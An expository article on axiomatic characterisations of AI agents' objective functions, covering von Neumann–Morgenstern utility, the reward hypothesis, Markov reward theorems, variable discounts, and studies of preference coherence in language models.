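# Axioms for the objective functions of AI agents

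## What it means to characterise an objective by axioms

An objective, or objective function, is a rule that ranks what an agent could bring about, usually by giving each possibility a number. A chess program's objective might give 1 to a win, ½ to a draw and 0 to a loss. One way to study objectives is to write down a particular one and see what an agent with that objective does. The other way, called axiomatic characterisation, is to state conditions (axioms) that any acceptable ranking should meet and prove what mathematical form the objective must then take.

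Characterising an objective by axioms means proving that a preference relation, which ranks possibilities in pairs without assigning them numbers, meets certain axioms if and only if an objective of a certain form expresses it. Economists call such a result a representation theorem. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti pioneered the approach in the 1920s and 1930s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its most famous theorem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). *What are axiomatizations good for?* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2019) defines an axiomatisation as an equivalence between a theoretical account of decision making and conditions on data that are presumably observable. Researchers in artificial intelligence have adopted the method partly because it separates an agent's purpose from what the agent can see and how it learns.

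### The objective and what surrounds it

A household robot is in a kitchen with dirty dishes in the sink and a vase beside them. The robot may wash the dishes without harming the vase (*clean*), leave the dishes alone (*untouched*), or knock the vase to the floor (*broken*). Its objective ranks these outcomes in that order, from best to worst. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. For example, if the robot's arm slips and breaks the vase one time in ten, washing the dishes gives a lottery with a 90% chance of *clean* and a 10% chance of *broken*.

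The robot's behaviour depends on the ranking, the information structure and the learning rule together. The information structure specifies who observes what, when, and with what probabilities, including whether the robot's camera covers the corner where the vase stands. The learning rule determines how the robot changes its beliefs or its way of acting in response to data, for instance by lowering its estimate of slips after fifty washes without one. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a delivery drone with a friendly goal but a map that wrongly labels a highway as the delivery address, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic.

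Suppose the objective makes untouched exactly as good as an 80% chance of clean with a 20% chance of broken. A robot that believes its arm slips one time in ten will wash up. If it comes to believe that the arm slips three times in ten, it will leave the dishes where they are, even though its objective has not changed. An owner who comes home to dirty dishes cannot tell whether the objective puts an extreme penalty on broken vases or the robot underestimates how reliable its arm is. As Levine notes, many pairings of a goal with a model of the world fit the same behaviour, so nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions.

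Experimenters can tell a goal from a habit by changing the situation and seeing whether behaviour changes too. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes experiments that move the water in a maze. Psychologists take it as evidence of a goal if a rat stops running to the old spot after very little training, and call it a habit if the rat keeps running there.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, put the separation into symbols. A history is a finite sequence of observations and actions: o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂ and so on. In the kitchen one might run: dishes in view, reach, vase wobbling, stop. The environment, e, gives the probability of the next observation after each history. The policy, π, is the rule by which the agent picks its next action, possibly at random, once it has that observation. Multiplying the two together step by step gives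 the probability of a whole history:

P(o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ) = ∏ᵢ e(oᵢ | o₁, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) · π(aᵢ | o₁, a₁, …, oᵢ)

An environment and a policy together produce a lottery over histories. The preference relation ranks such lotteries but is not part of them. Bowling and colleagues write that goals in this sense "make no reference to the environment". The environment only limits which lotteries an agent can actually get. For example, a robot's ranking covers histories in which its arm is broken, even if the arm never breaks.

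An axiom on objectives constrains the preference relation and leaves the other parts free. For example, if clean ranks above untouched and untouched above broken, then clean must rank above broken, whatever the camera shows. Axioms on the other parts are easy to mistake for axioms on objectives. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing language models with a theorem of de Finetti's that concerns only belief. Suppose a robot gives 60% to the vase falling and 60% to its not falling. It would pay 60 cents each for two tickets, one worth a dollar if the vase falls and the other worth a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the robot is certain to lose 20 cents. De Finetti proved that stated probabilities avoid every such sure loss if and only if they fit a probability measure.

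Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem covers both belief and objective. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) applies it to a customer-service agent acting for a human. The theorem derives a probability for each state of the world and a "taste" for each outcome from the human's preferences among acts with uncertain results. Sunehag and Hutter focus even less on the objective. They take the environment and the reward as fixed and ask which agents count as rational. Bowling and colleagues contrast this work with their own.

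In what follows, we consider how much we can determine about an objective before saying anything about observation and learning.

### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern lotteries. A ≽ B means that the agent ranks lottery A at least as high as lottery B, A ~ B means that it ranks them equally (indifference), and A ≻ B means that it ranks A strictly higher. For a probability p, the mixture pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that runs A with probability p and C otherwise. Only the probabilities of the final outcomes matter, so a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries is equivalent to a single lottery with the probabilities multiplied out. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* lists this as a separate axiom, nicknamed "no fun in gambling", in its section *Preferences and Utility*. Most other presentations build it into the notation,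 where it is easy to miss.

*Completeness* requires that for any A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. This allows indifference between A and B, but not the absence of any ranking, for example of justice against mercy. The textbook's argument for the axiom is that an agent has to act, and in acting it at least implicitly prefers one result to another. The argument is weaker than it looks, because an agent forced to act might pick between two results it cannot compare.

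*Transitivity* requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The usual defence is the money-pump argument. A robot that ranked clean above untouched, untouched above broken, and broken above clean would pay a little for each swap to an option it ranked higher. After three swaps it would be back where it began, with less money.

*Independence* requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes how the two rank. So pA + (1 − p)C must rank at least as high as pB + (1 − p)C exactly when A ≽ B, whatever the third lottery C is and whatever the probability p, as long as p is above 0 and below 1. Suppose a coin toss decides the outcome, and tails means a broken vase whichever option the robot chooses. The robot should then rank a clean kitchen on heads against an untouched kitchen on heads just as it ranks a clean kitchen against an untouched one,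 because the outcome on tails is the same for both options. Critics have attacked this axiom more than any other.

*Continuity* requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, then for some p between 0 and 1 the mixture pA + (1 − p)C is exactly as good as B. In the robot example, p is 80%, the probability of "clean" at which the gamble between "clean" and "broken" is as good as "untouched". The axiom rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is worth taking for an ordinary gain.

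### From break-even points to a utility function

A utility function u assigns a number to each outcome, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of those numbers weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, for a finite set of outcomes, a preference relation on lotteries satisfies the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B.

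Preferences that rank options by expected utility satisfy all four axioms. Any two real numbers can be compared, and their order is transitive, so the preferences are complete and transitive. Independence holds because mixing both A and B with C multiplies the difference between their expected utilities by p, which is positive and so cannot change the sign. Continuity holds because, as p increases from 0 to 1, the expected utility of pA + (1 − p)C changes linearly from C's value to A's, so it equals B's value at some point if B's value lies between them.

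Going from axioms to numbers takes more work, because we have to construct the numbers. There are finitely many outcomes and the ranking is complete and transitive, so there is a best outcome and a worst one, here clean and broken. If these two are equally good, every outcome gets 0 and the proof is done. Otherwise, we set u(clean) = 1 and u(broken) = 0. Continuity guarantees a break-even point for each outcome in between, and we use that point as the outcome's utility, so u(untouched) = 0.8.

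That number would be useless if untouched had a second break-even point, but independence rules this out. Suppose one gamble gives a 90% chance of clean, another gives a 70% chance, and both otherwise give broken. Both gambles share a 70% chance of clean and a 10% chance of broken. They differ only in the remaining 20%, where the first gives clean and the second gives broken. Independence lets us ignore the shared part, so the first gamble is strictly better. The same reasoning applies to any two such gambles, so the one with the higher chance of clean, the best outcome, is always better.

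Take a lottery over all three outcomes: 50% clean, 30% untouched, 20% broken. By independence, we can replace the 30 percentage points of untouched with their equivalent, 24 points of clean and 6 of broken, without making the lottery better or worse. The result is a gamble with 74% clean and 26% broken, and the original lottery's expected utility is also 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.74. Every lottery reduces in this way to a gamble between best and worst, with its expected utility as the chance of the best. The previous step already put those gambles in order, which completes the proof. Washing up is therefore better than leaving the dishes, which has utility 0.8, if the arm slips one time in ten (expected utility 0.9), but worse if it slips three times in ten (0.7).

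The designer could have chosen numbers other than 1 and 0. With 50 for clean and −50 for broken, untouched would get 30, since it has to lie 80% of the way up. In general, a second function v expresses the same preferences as u exactly when v(x) = a·u(x) + b for some positive a and any b. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature, but the ratio of gaps is fixed, so the step from broken to untouched is four times the step from untouched to clean on either scale. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of "7" means nothing until someone ties it to a preference. Because the unit is arbitrary, the utilities of two agents have no common unit, which becomes a difficulty when one objective has to serve several people.

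The agent's ranking of lotteries determines the spacing between the numbers assigned to outcomes. A ranking of sure outcomes alone fixes only their order, so any three numbers in the right order (3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1) express it equally well.

Computers have checked proofs of the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, wrote one for Isabelle, a program that verifies every inference, and Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote one for Lean 4 that covers both the existence and the uniqueness of the utility function. Li's continuity axiom, as printed, applies even when the middle lottery ties with the top one. In that case some mixture of the top lottery with a worse one would have to be strictly better than the top lottery, but independence makes it strictly worse. Taken literally, only an agent indifferent between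 all lotteries meets Li's axioms. Requiring the middle lottery to lie strictly between the other two removes the contradiction, and the classical theorem is unaffected. A proof checker confirms what follows from the stated axioms, but a person still has to check that they are the intended ones.

### What the "if and only if" gives

One direction of the theorem provides a test. If an agent has a utility function of this kind, its preferences satisfy all four axioms, so a single violation proves that no such function exists. Three answers that form a cycle are enough to prove this, and the tester doesn't need a theory of what the agent wants.

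The theorem also shows that any preferences satisfying the axioms can be represented by expected utility. The robot's three outcomes allow infinitely many comparisons between lotteries, but once we know the best and worst outcomes, a single number, the middle outcome's utility of 0.8, settles them all. With k outcomes, it takes k − 2 numbers. This is a great saving when there are few outcomes, but it helps less when the outcomes are histories. With ten possible observations and five actions at each step, there are about 10¹⁷ histories of ten steps, each with its own utility. Making such an objective manageable requires further axioms, and the best-known ones reduce it to a reward for each step.

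Andrews points out that if the axioms are necessary and sufficient, a system that satisfies them all on some set of answers cannot fail any further test of the same kind of rationality on those answers. But the classical axioms cover every conceivable comparison, and a tester has only finitely many. Continuity cannot be tested on finite data at all, because it asserts that a break-even point exists somewhere, and no finite list of answers can show that there is none. Andrews therefore turns to theorems made for finite data, such as Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem, which gives the exact condition for a list of purchases at known prices to fit some utility function.

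Neither direction restricts which utility function the agent has. A robot that ranks broken first and clean last, with a break-even point in between, satisfies every axiom.

### Demands, wishes and descriptions

The same four axioms can serve as requirements of rationality, as a designer's wishes for a system to be built, or as claims about how an existing system behaves. Evidence that refutes an axiom in one of these uses may not refute it in another.

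In the Allais paradox, from 1953, many people prefer a sure million dollars to a lottery with a 10% chance of 2.5 million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10% chance of 2.5 million to an 11% chance of one million. The two pairs differ only in an 89% branch that both options share, worth one million in the first pair and nothing in the second, so the independence axiom forbids this combination of preferences. The axiom therefore fails as a description of people, but it may survive as a demand, since its defender can reply that people are making a mistake. Bowling and colleagues make a related reply when they separate the expression of a goal from the behaviour that emerges in its pursuit. Critics can answer that a preference so common and so stable under reflection needs a better argument against it than the axiom itself.

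When someone offers an axiom as a demand, it mostly adds persuasion, as Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. Telling people to maximise a function sounds odd where emotions are at stake, but asking whether their preferences should be complete and transitive sounds reasonable, and the theorem shows that the two demands are equivalent. The axioms therefore add no new evidence. If 78% of the people in a data set never contradict utility maximisation, then exactly 78% never contradict the equivalent axioms.

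A designer, by contrast, can choose axioms for how a machine should behave. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that a safe system should lack completeness, and that its utilities should break continuity by letting some considerations outweigh others without limit. This is a claim about design, so nobody could refute it by observing how present systems choose. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also addresses what a designer might want. It extends AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises an external reward signal, to more general utility functions, arguing that alignment may call for a "modular and user-specifiable utility function", which someone could replace without rebuilding the rest of the agent.

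When the preferences are the designer's rather than the agent's, Bowling and colleagues define the ranking over histories of what the designer observes, which may include things hidden from the agent. For example, the owner sees the pieces of the vase even if the robot's camera does not. Training an agent on an objective also does not guarantee that the agent will pursue it. Levine points out that agents trained to maximise a reward often do not adopt that reward as their own goal, especially when they work in conditions unlike those of training.

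Much recent work has tested how well the axioms describe large language models, with mixed results. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, gave 23 models forced choices among 500 written outcomes. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. The value models placed on a lottery also came closer to its expected utility as model size increased. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), by Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, tested all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found that models that reason before answering comply more often than those that don't.

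In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubted that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices proves much. They took 100 statements from the earlier list, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. If a model's ranking is coherent, it should never favour an alternative more often as the statement improves. GPT-5.4 met this standard on 41.3% of the resulting curves without reasoning and 58.6% with it, and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better in both conditions. The standard is strict, since a curve fails if there is one small dip among its seven points, but these rates are far from the near-absence of cycles in the earlier study.

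Averaging may explain part of the difference. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, in twelve sets of vignettes each. A single ranking fitted the majority choices in 36 of the 60 sets. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when they averaged over all the sets, four of the five models showed a transitive ranking that matched none of the individual sets. *Utility Engineering* also pools answers across the two orders of presentation, so some of the transitivity it reports could come from the pooling. Wasson and colleagues ran their models with reasoning switched off, which probably made the choices look less consistent than they otherwise would. For the models in these studies, the axioms describe averages better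 than they describe the single choices on which a deployed agent acts.

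## Axioms that turn a ranking of histories into rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward it receives after each step. The field's working assumption is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton and Michael Littman, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of those rewards. Bowling and colleagues explain that the hypothesis matters because, if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy put it, and every goal can be expressed as a reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

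Whether the hypothesis is true depends on what counts as a goal. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that it is trivially true if a goal is just a list of the right action for each state, because the designer can give a reward of +1 for the listed action and −1 for any other. Unlike such a list, a ranking of histories also determines which of two faulty ways of acting is worse, but it is much harder to turn into rewards.

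### A reward that needs the whole past

We can apply the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to lotteries over finite histories. The set of finite histories is infinite but countable, and the theorem still gives each history h a utility u(h). The zero point is arbitrary, so we can set u(ε) = 0, where ε is the empty history.

A step t is one observation and the action that follows it. Write h·t for the history h followed by t. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for t as the utility it adds:

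r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

When we add these rewards along a history, the intermediate utilities cancel and the sum is the utility of the whole history. So the four axioms alone imply the reward hypothesis, if a reward may depend on anything that has happened so far.

Suppose a household robot has to give a dog one heart pill. The reward for giving a pill is positive if the dog hasn't had one and negative if it has, so whoever computes the reward has to remember whether the dog has had one. In general they have to remember everything that has happened, which may be beyond any real agent or observer. The standard algorithms of reinforcement learning assume a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step. To get one, we need a further axiom about how the ranking depends on the past.

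### Consistent plans and a variable discount

Tjalling Koopmans derived discounted sums of value from axioms in 1960, and most later work dealt with streams of income or consumption without chance. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) asked what form a rational agent's objective must take under uncertainty. Pitis ranks prospects, each of which is a starting state and a policy to follow from it. Finished histories would be awkward to rank because the agent may have taken a terrible risk and escaped harm, and it is unclear whether that risk should count against the history.

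Pitis assumes that the ranking of prospects does not depend on the time or on what happened earlier, and then states seven axioms. Four are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in a version for strict preference. The other three concern time:

- *Irrelevance of unrealisable actions*: if two policies would produce exactly the same process from a given state, they are equally good there.
- *Dynamic consistency*: just before taking an action, the agent ranks its plans for afterwards in the same order as it will once it has taken the action.
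- *Horizon continuity*: following a policy for n steps and then switching to another comes as close as we like, in utility, to following the first policy forever, if n is large enough.

Dynamic consistency does most of the work. Fix a state s and an action a, and consider all the plans Π the agent could follow after a. We can score each plan by its utility before the action, U(s, aΠ), or by its expected utility from the next state s′ onwards. Dynamic consistency makes the two scores express the same preferences. But two utility functions that express the same preferences over lotteries can differ only by a positive factor and a constant. Calling the constant R(s, a) and the factor Γ(s, a), we get

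U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, Π)]

The constant is a reward and the factor, Γ, is a discount. Reinforcement learning usually uses one discount, such as 0.9, for every step, but the argument does not require Γ to be the same for all states and actions.

Pitis shows with an example that this freedom matters. A walker moves forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path, and can drop one level at a time but never climb back. Staying forever on the high path has utility 50, on the middle path 0, and on the low path 100. Dropping at once from the middle path to the low one has utility 80, and dropping from the high path to the low one in two steps has utility 70. If the walker first takes one more step on the starting level, these utilities fall to 70 and 60.

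With a fixed discount of 0.9, the extra step on the middle path must have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, and the extra step on the high path a reward of 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3. Repeating a step forever multiplies its reward by 10, so the middle path is worth −20 and the high path −30, even though the high path should be better. Every fixed discount below 1 reverses the order in the same way. Variable discounts can fit all the numbers. For example, each step on the high path could have a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5, and each step on the middle path a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875.

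The discount may even exceed 1, so that a step makes everything after it matter more. Earlier derivations of the same formula, by Meyer in 1976 and Epstein in 1983, ruled this out by requiring every infinite history to have a bounded utility. A step with a discount above 1 would break the bound if it were repeated often enough. Pitis replies that nobody has to rank impossible histories, such as a chess game in which White plays e4 on every move. Suppose the walker trips on half of all steps along the high path and slides to the middle one, and each attempted step has a reward of 25 and a discount of 1.2. If the walker tries to stay on the high path and drops to the low path after a trip, the utility X satisfies X = 25 + 1.2(0.5X + 0.5 × 80). This gives X = 182.5, which is finite because the walker is certain to trip eventually.

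Pitis also proves that, for any fixed discount below 1, some reward function has the same optimal policy as the true utility, with the same value. A fixed discount would therefore be enough if agents always found the optimal policy. But agents often end up with a suboptimal policy, so the reward also has to rank suboptimal policies correctly, and the cliff example shows that it may not do so with a fixed discount.

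Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, extends the argument to agents that choose their actions partly at random. The rewards and discounts come from the same axioms, which now apply only to chance in the environment. An agent that does its own randomising could still choose differently, and Pitis allows that freedom to have value. Two further axioms, on how choice probabilities and values depend on the available actions, imply that a state's value is (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ), where Q is the value of each action and β > 0 measures how strongly the agent favours better ones. With β = 1 and two actions worth 0 each, the state is worth ln 2, about 0.69, whereas it would be worth 0 if someone else imposed a coin toss between the same actions. Adding a third action that merely duplicates one of the first two raises the state's value to ln 3, about 1.10, and Pitis accepts that the axioms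 fit poorly when actions resemble one another.

### Three ways to disregard the past

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh went back to ranking finite histories and replaced Pitis's additions with a single axiom. In their setting, the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. Their axiom, *memorylessness*, concerns a history h that ends in some state and two lotteries L and M over what happens from that state on:

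h·L ≽ h·M if and only if L ≽ M

So if the robot would rather wash up than sweep when it starts the day in the kitchen, it would still rather wash up after a morning of other chores that ended in the same state. The ranking of futures after a step t matches the ranking without it, so the utilities u(t·h) and u(h) again differ only by a positive factor and a constant, and u(t·h) = r(t) + m(t)u(h). Utility can now be specified with two numbers per step instead of one number per history. The factor m(t), called a reward multiplier, is a discount that may exceed 1.

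Under memorylessness, a history can be better than a rival in both halves and still be worse overall. Suppose the first half of one history earns 2 and has a multiplier of 0.1, which applies to the value of the second half, while the first half of the rival earns 1 and has a multiplier of 1. If their second halves are worth 10 and 9 respectively, the first history totals 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 and the rival totals 1 + 1 × 9 = 10.

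A stronger axiom, *additivity*, rules this out. It allows us to change what came before in one branch of a lottery, provided we make the same change in the equally likely branch of the lottery we compare it with. To see the effect, start from two lotteries that are obviously equally good, because they are the same coin toss written in two orders: ½h + ½ε and ½ε + ½h. Now put the step t in front of the first branch on each side. Additivity says that they must remain equally good:

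½(t·h) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½h

In terms of utilities, this means r(t) + m(t)u(h) = r(t) + u(h), so m(t) = 1 whenever u(h) is not 0. The objective is then an unweighted sum of rewards.

*Path-obliviousness* is stricter still, since only the first and last states count. The utility of a history from s to s′ is then φ(s′) − φ(s), where the potential φ gives each state a number. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest chess and freestyle swimming as activities where only the result matters, and gymnastics and diving as activities where the performance matters. In the kitchen example, a robot with this objective would assign the same utility to leaving the vase alone as to smashing it and putting an identical one in its place.

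### From preference gaps to a Markov reward

Bowling and colleagues work with histories of observations and actions in any environment, and drop the assumption that the agent sees the state. Their new axiom expresses the size of a preference without using numbers.

Suppose we want to say that A is better than B by exactly as much as C is better than D. With utilities, we would write u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Moving terms across gives u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), and halving both sides turns each into the expected utility of a coin toss. So we can make the same statement as an indifference between lotteries:

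½A + ½D ~ ½B + ½C

To say that the first gap is α times the second, we weight the coin. From u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C), dividing by 1 + α gives

1/(1+α) · A + α/(1+α) · D ~ 1/(1+α) · B + α/(1+α) · C

Now compare the gap between two futures before and after we put a step t in front of both. The axiom, *Temporal γ-Indifference*, requires the gap between t·A and t·B to be γ(t) times the gap between A and B, where γ is a discount function with values from 0 to 1. Written as a preference, that is

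1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1+γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) · A

When γ(t) = 1, the coin is fair and the axiom is easier to picture. Two futures are equally likely, and one of them will have t in front of it. The agent is equally likely to go through t either way, and it doesn't care which future t delays, even if it much prefers one to the other.

The reward follows in three lines. Let A be any history h and let B be the empty history ε, with u(ε) = 0. Taking expected utilities on both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) leaves u(t·h) + γ(t)u(ε) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h). The second term is 0. If we call u(t) the reward r(t), then

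u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Conversely, if a utility obeys this formula, it also obeys the formula for lotteries, since expectations are linear. So u(t·A) − γ(t)u(A) and u(t·B) − γ(t)u(B) both equal r(t) for any lotteries A and B, and rearranging gives the axiom. The two directions together give the Markov Reward Theorem: a preference relation on lotteries over histories satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and Temporal γ-Indifference if and only if rewards and discounts of this form express it. The reward function is unique up to the choice of unit.

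Let a be the step in which the robot wipes the counter and b the step in which it gives the dog a pill. Set r(a) = 1 and r(b) = 4, with a discount of ½ for both. Wiping first gives u(ab) = 1 + ½ × 4 = 3, and giving the pill first gives u(ba) = 4 + ½ × 1 = 4.5. To check the axiom for t = a, A = b and B = ε, we use the weights 2/3 and 1/3. The left side is 2/3 × u(ab) + 1/3 × u(ε) = 2. The right side is 2/3 × u(a) + 1/3 × u(b) = 2/3 + 4/3, which is also 2.

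The theorem greatly reduces what a designer has to specify. With ten observations and five actions, 50 rewards and 50 discounts replace the utilities of about 10¹⁷ ten-step histories. Bowling and colleagues give an algorithm that finds these rewards and discounts by ranking only the empty history, single steps, and the same steps done twice, and then locating break-even points. The reward for a step is its own utility, and the discount is γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1. For example, wiping the counter once has utility 1 and wiping it twice has utility 1.5, so γ(a) = 1.5/1 − 1 = ½. If a step has utility zero, the formula divides by zero, and the designer would have to ask about some other continuation.

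### What the discount function selects

Applying the formula again and again to a history of three steps gives

u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

Each reward is weighted by the product of all the discounts before it. If the discount γ is the same number below 1 at every step, the objective is the usual discounted sum, in which later rewards count for less. If γ is 0 at a step that ends a game, nothing after that step counts, and the objective is episodic. If γ is 1 everywhere, all rewards count equally. Under the theorem, the preference relation determines which of these forms applies, though designers of learning systems often treat the choice as a technical matter.

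When γ is 1, totals may grow without limit, so we can't compare policies by their final sums. Bowling and colleagues compare running totals instead. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its expected total is always at least as high. This rule ranks two policies the same way as average reward per step whenever their averages differ. For example, if one policy earns 1 on every step and another earns 100 on the first step and 0.9 on each later step, the second is ahead until their totals are equal at step 991, and the first leads from step 992 on. But if two policies keep overtaking each other forever, the rule ranks neither above the other, even though the underlying preferences over lotteries are complete.

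A discount can also represent the chance that the process ends. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that their undiscounted sums can have the same effect as a discount factor γ if the process ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. A reward ten steps away then counts for less because the agent is less likely to reach it.

The axiom of Bowling and colleagues is equivalent to memorylessness if γ can be any positive number. They say the equivalence also holds if γ can be 0, but it does not. A discount of 0 makes all futures after a step equally good, whereas memorylessness requires a better future to stay better after any step. Memorylessness therefore cannot accommodate a step that ends an episode. Utilities stay finite here without an upper limit of 1 on γ, because the histories are finite. Imposing that limit is a substantive claim that no step can make what follows matter more, and Pitis's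 axioms do not imply it.

### One pill and no more

The reward in the example above would be bad for the dog. Two pills have utility 4 + ½ × 4 = 6 and three have 7, so the robot would keep giving pills. The owner wants b to occur exactly once. A utility over histories can express this by assigning 1 to histories in which b occurs exactly once and 0 to all others. The resulting preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, since they favour whichever lottery has the higher chance of exactly one pill.

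No Markov reward expresses this goal. One pill has utility 1, so r(b) = 1. Two pills have utility 0, so r(b) + γ(b)r(b) = 0, which forces γ(b) = −1. The axiom doesn't allow negative discounts, and even if it did, three pills would have utility 1 + (−1) × 0 = 1 instead of 0.

Rewards and discounts can express similar goals. For b *at least* once, r(b) = 1 and γ(b) = 0, so that nothing after the first pill counts, and every other step has a reward of 0 and a discount of 1. For b as often as possible, r(b) = 1 and all discounts are 1. "Exactly once" is difficult because the first pill reverses the ranking of futures. Before the first pill, a future with one pill is better than a future with none, and afterward it is worse.

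### When the past should not matter

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend memorylessness by arguing that if the current state contains everything relevant to predicting the future, it seems reasonable that it should also contain everything needed to compare futures. They also show that, under this axiom, some optimal policy depends only on the current state as long as every policy has a well-defined value, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there.

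The step from prediction to comparison is open to doubt. The argument works well for past events that matter because of the traces they leave. A pill changes the dog's blood, and a state that recorded the dose would let the robot rank futures correctly without remembering anything. But people also care about the past for its own sake. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not had it yet. The earlier request may not affect what happens next in the room, but whether the robot should bring the coffee still depends on it.

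Attitudes to risk can also make the past relevant. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses between another 0 and another 1. Its objective is its average total minus a penalty for variance. If it always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of ¼. If it chooses the opposite of what it first received, its total is always 1. The second policy is better when the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but the agent must remember the first draw to follow it. Bowling and colleagues trace the problem to their fifth axiom, but independence also fails. A sure total of 2 beats a sure total of 1, but if we mix each of them half and half with a sure total of 1, the order reverses, because only the first mixture has any variance. Memory would let the agent follow the best policy here, but it wouldn't turn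 the objective into an expected utility.

The axiom is most plausible when the value of each step doesn't depend on the other steps. For example, if a delivery van earns the same amount for every parcel, the ranking of tomorrow's routes doesn't need to depend on past deliveries. The axiom is least plausible when steps replace or complete one another. The value of taking a pill can depend on whether one was already taken, keeping a promise depends on having made it, and whose turn it is depends on who went before.

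The theorem establishes exactly which rankings a Markov reward can express, and in that sense *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) is right to call the reward hypothesis "axiomatically settled". But whether people's actual goals are among those rankings remains open, so it is misleading to say without qualification that the theorem proves the hypothesis. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to satisfy all five axioms, and should ask each time whether that is appropriate.

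### Moving memory into the state

The usual reply to the pill example is that the state was too small. If the robot also observes a counter with the values *none*, *one* and *more*, the reward can be +1 when the counter moves from *none* to *one*, −1 when it moves from *one* to *more*, and 0 otherwise, with every discount equal to 1. The total is then 1 after exactly one pill and 0 in every other case, and each reward depends only on the latest step. Each reward is also a difference of potentials, with φ equal to 1 at *one* and 0 elsewhere, so the goal meets the strictest of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's conditions once the state includes the counter.

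Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove worked out this approach in 1996, and others have since automated much of it. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) converts each condition for a reward into a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as events occur. The paper then combines these automata with the environment's states. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses a reward machine, which is an automaton of this kind that also issues the rewards. The pill counter is a reward machine with three states.

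The reply works almost trivially. If a designer may add anything to the state, they can add the entire history, and then every utility over histories has a Markov reward, namely the r(t; h) we began with. So violating the fifth axiom shows only that a goal does not fit a particular description of the state, not that it is irrational. Transitivity is different, because adding memory to the state cannot repair a cyclic preference.

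There is also a technical gap, because the theorem as stated requires a ranking of all sequences of steps, including ones in which the counter jumps from *none* to *more* without any pills. Bowling and colleagues expect that a weaker version of the axiom, applying only to sequences the memory device could produce, would be enough.

Adding memory also increases the number of states. Ten separate "exactly once" goals, each with its own three-valued counter, multiply it by 3¹⁰, or 59,049. Storing full histories takes far more states. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) puts the number for histories of length H on the order of (|S| + |A|) to the power H, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The same paper shows that much less memory can be enough in special cases, such as one extra number per objective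 to combine objectives with different discount rates.

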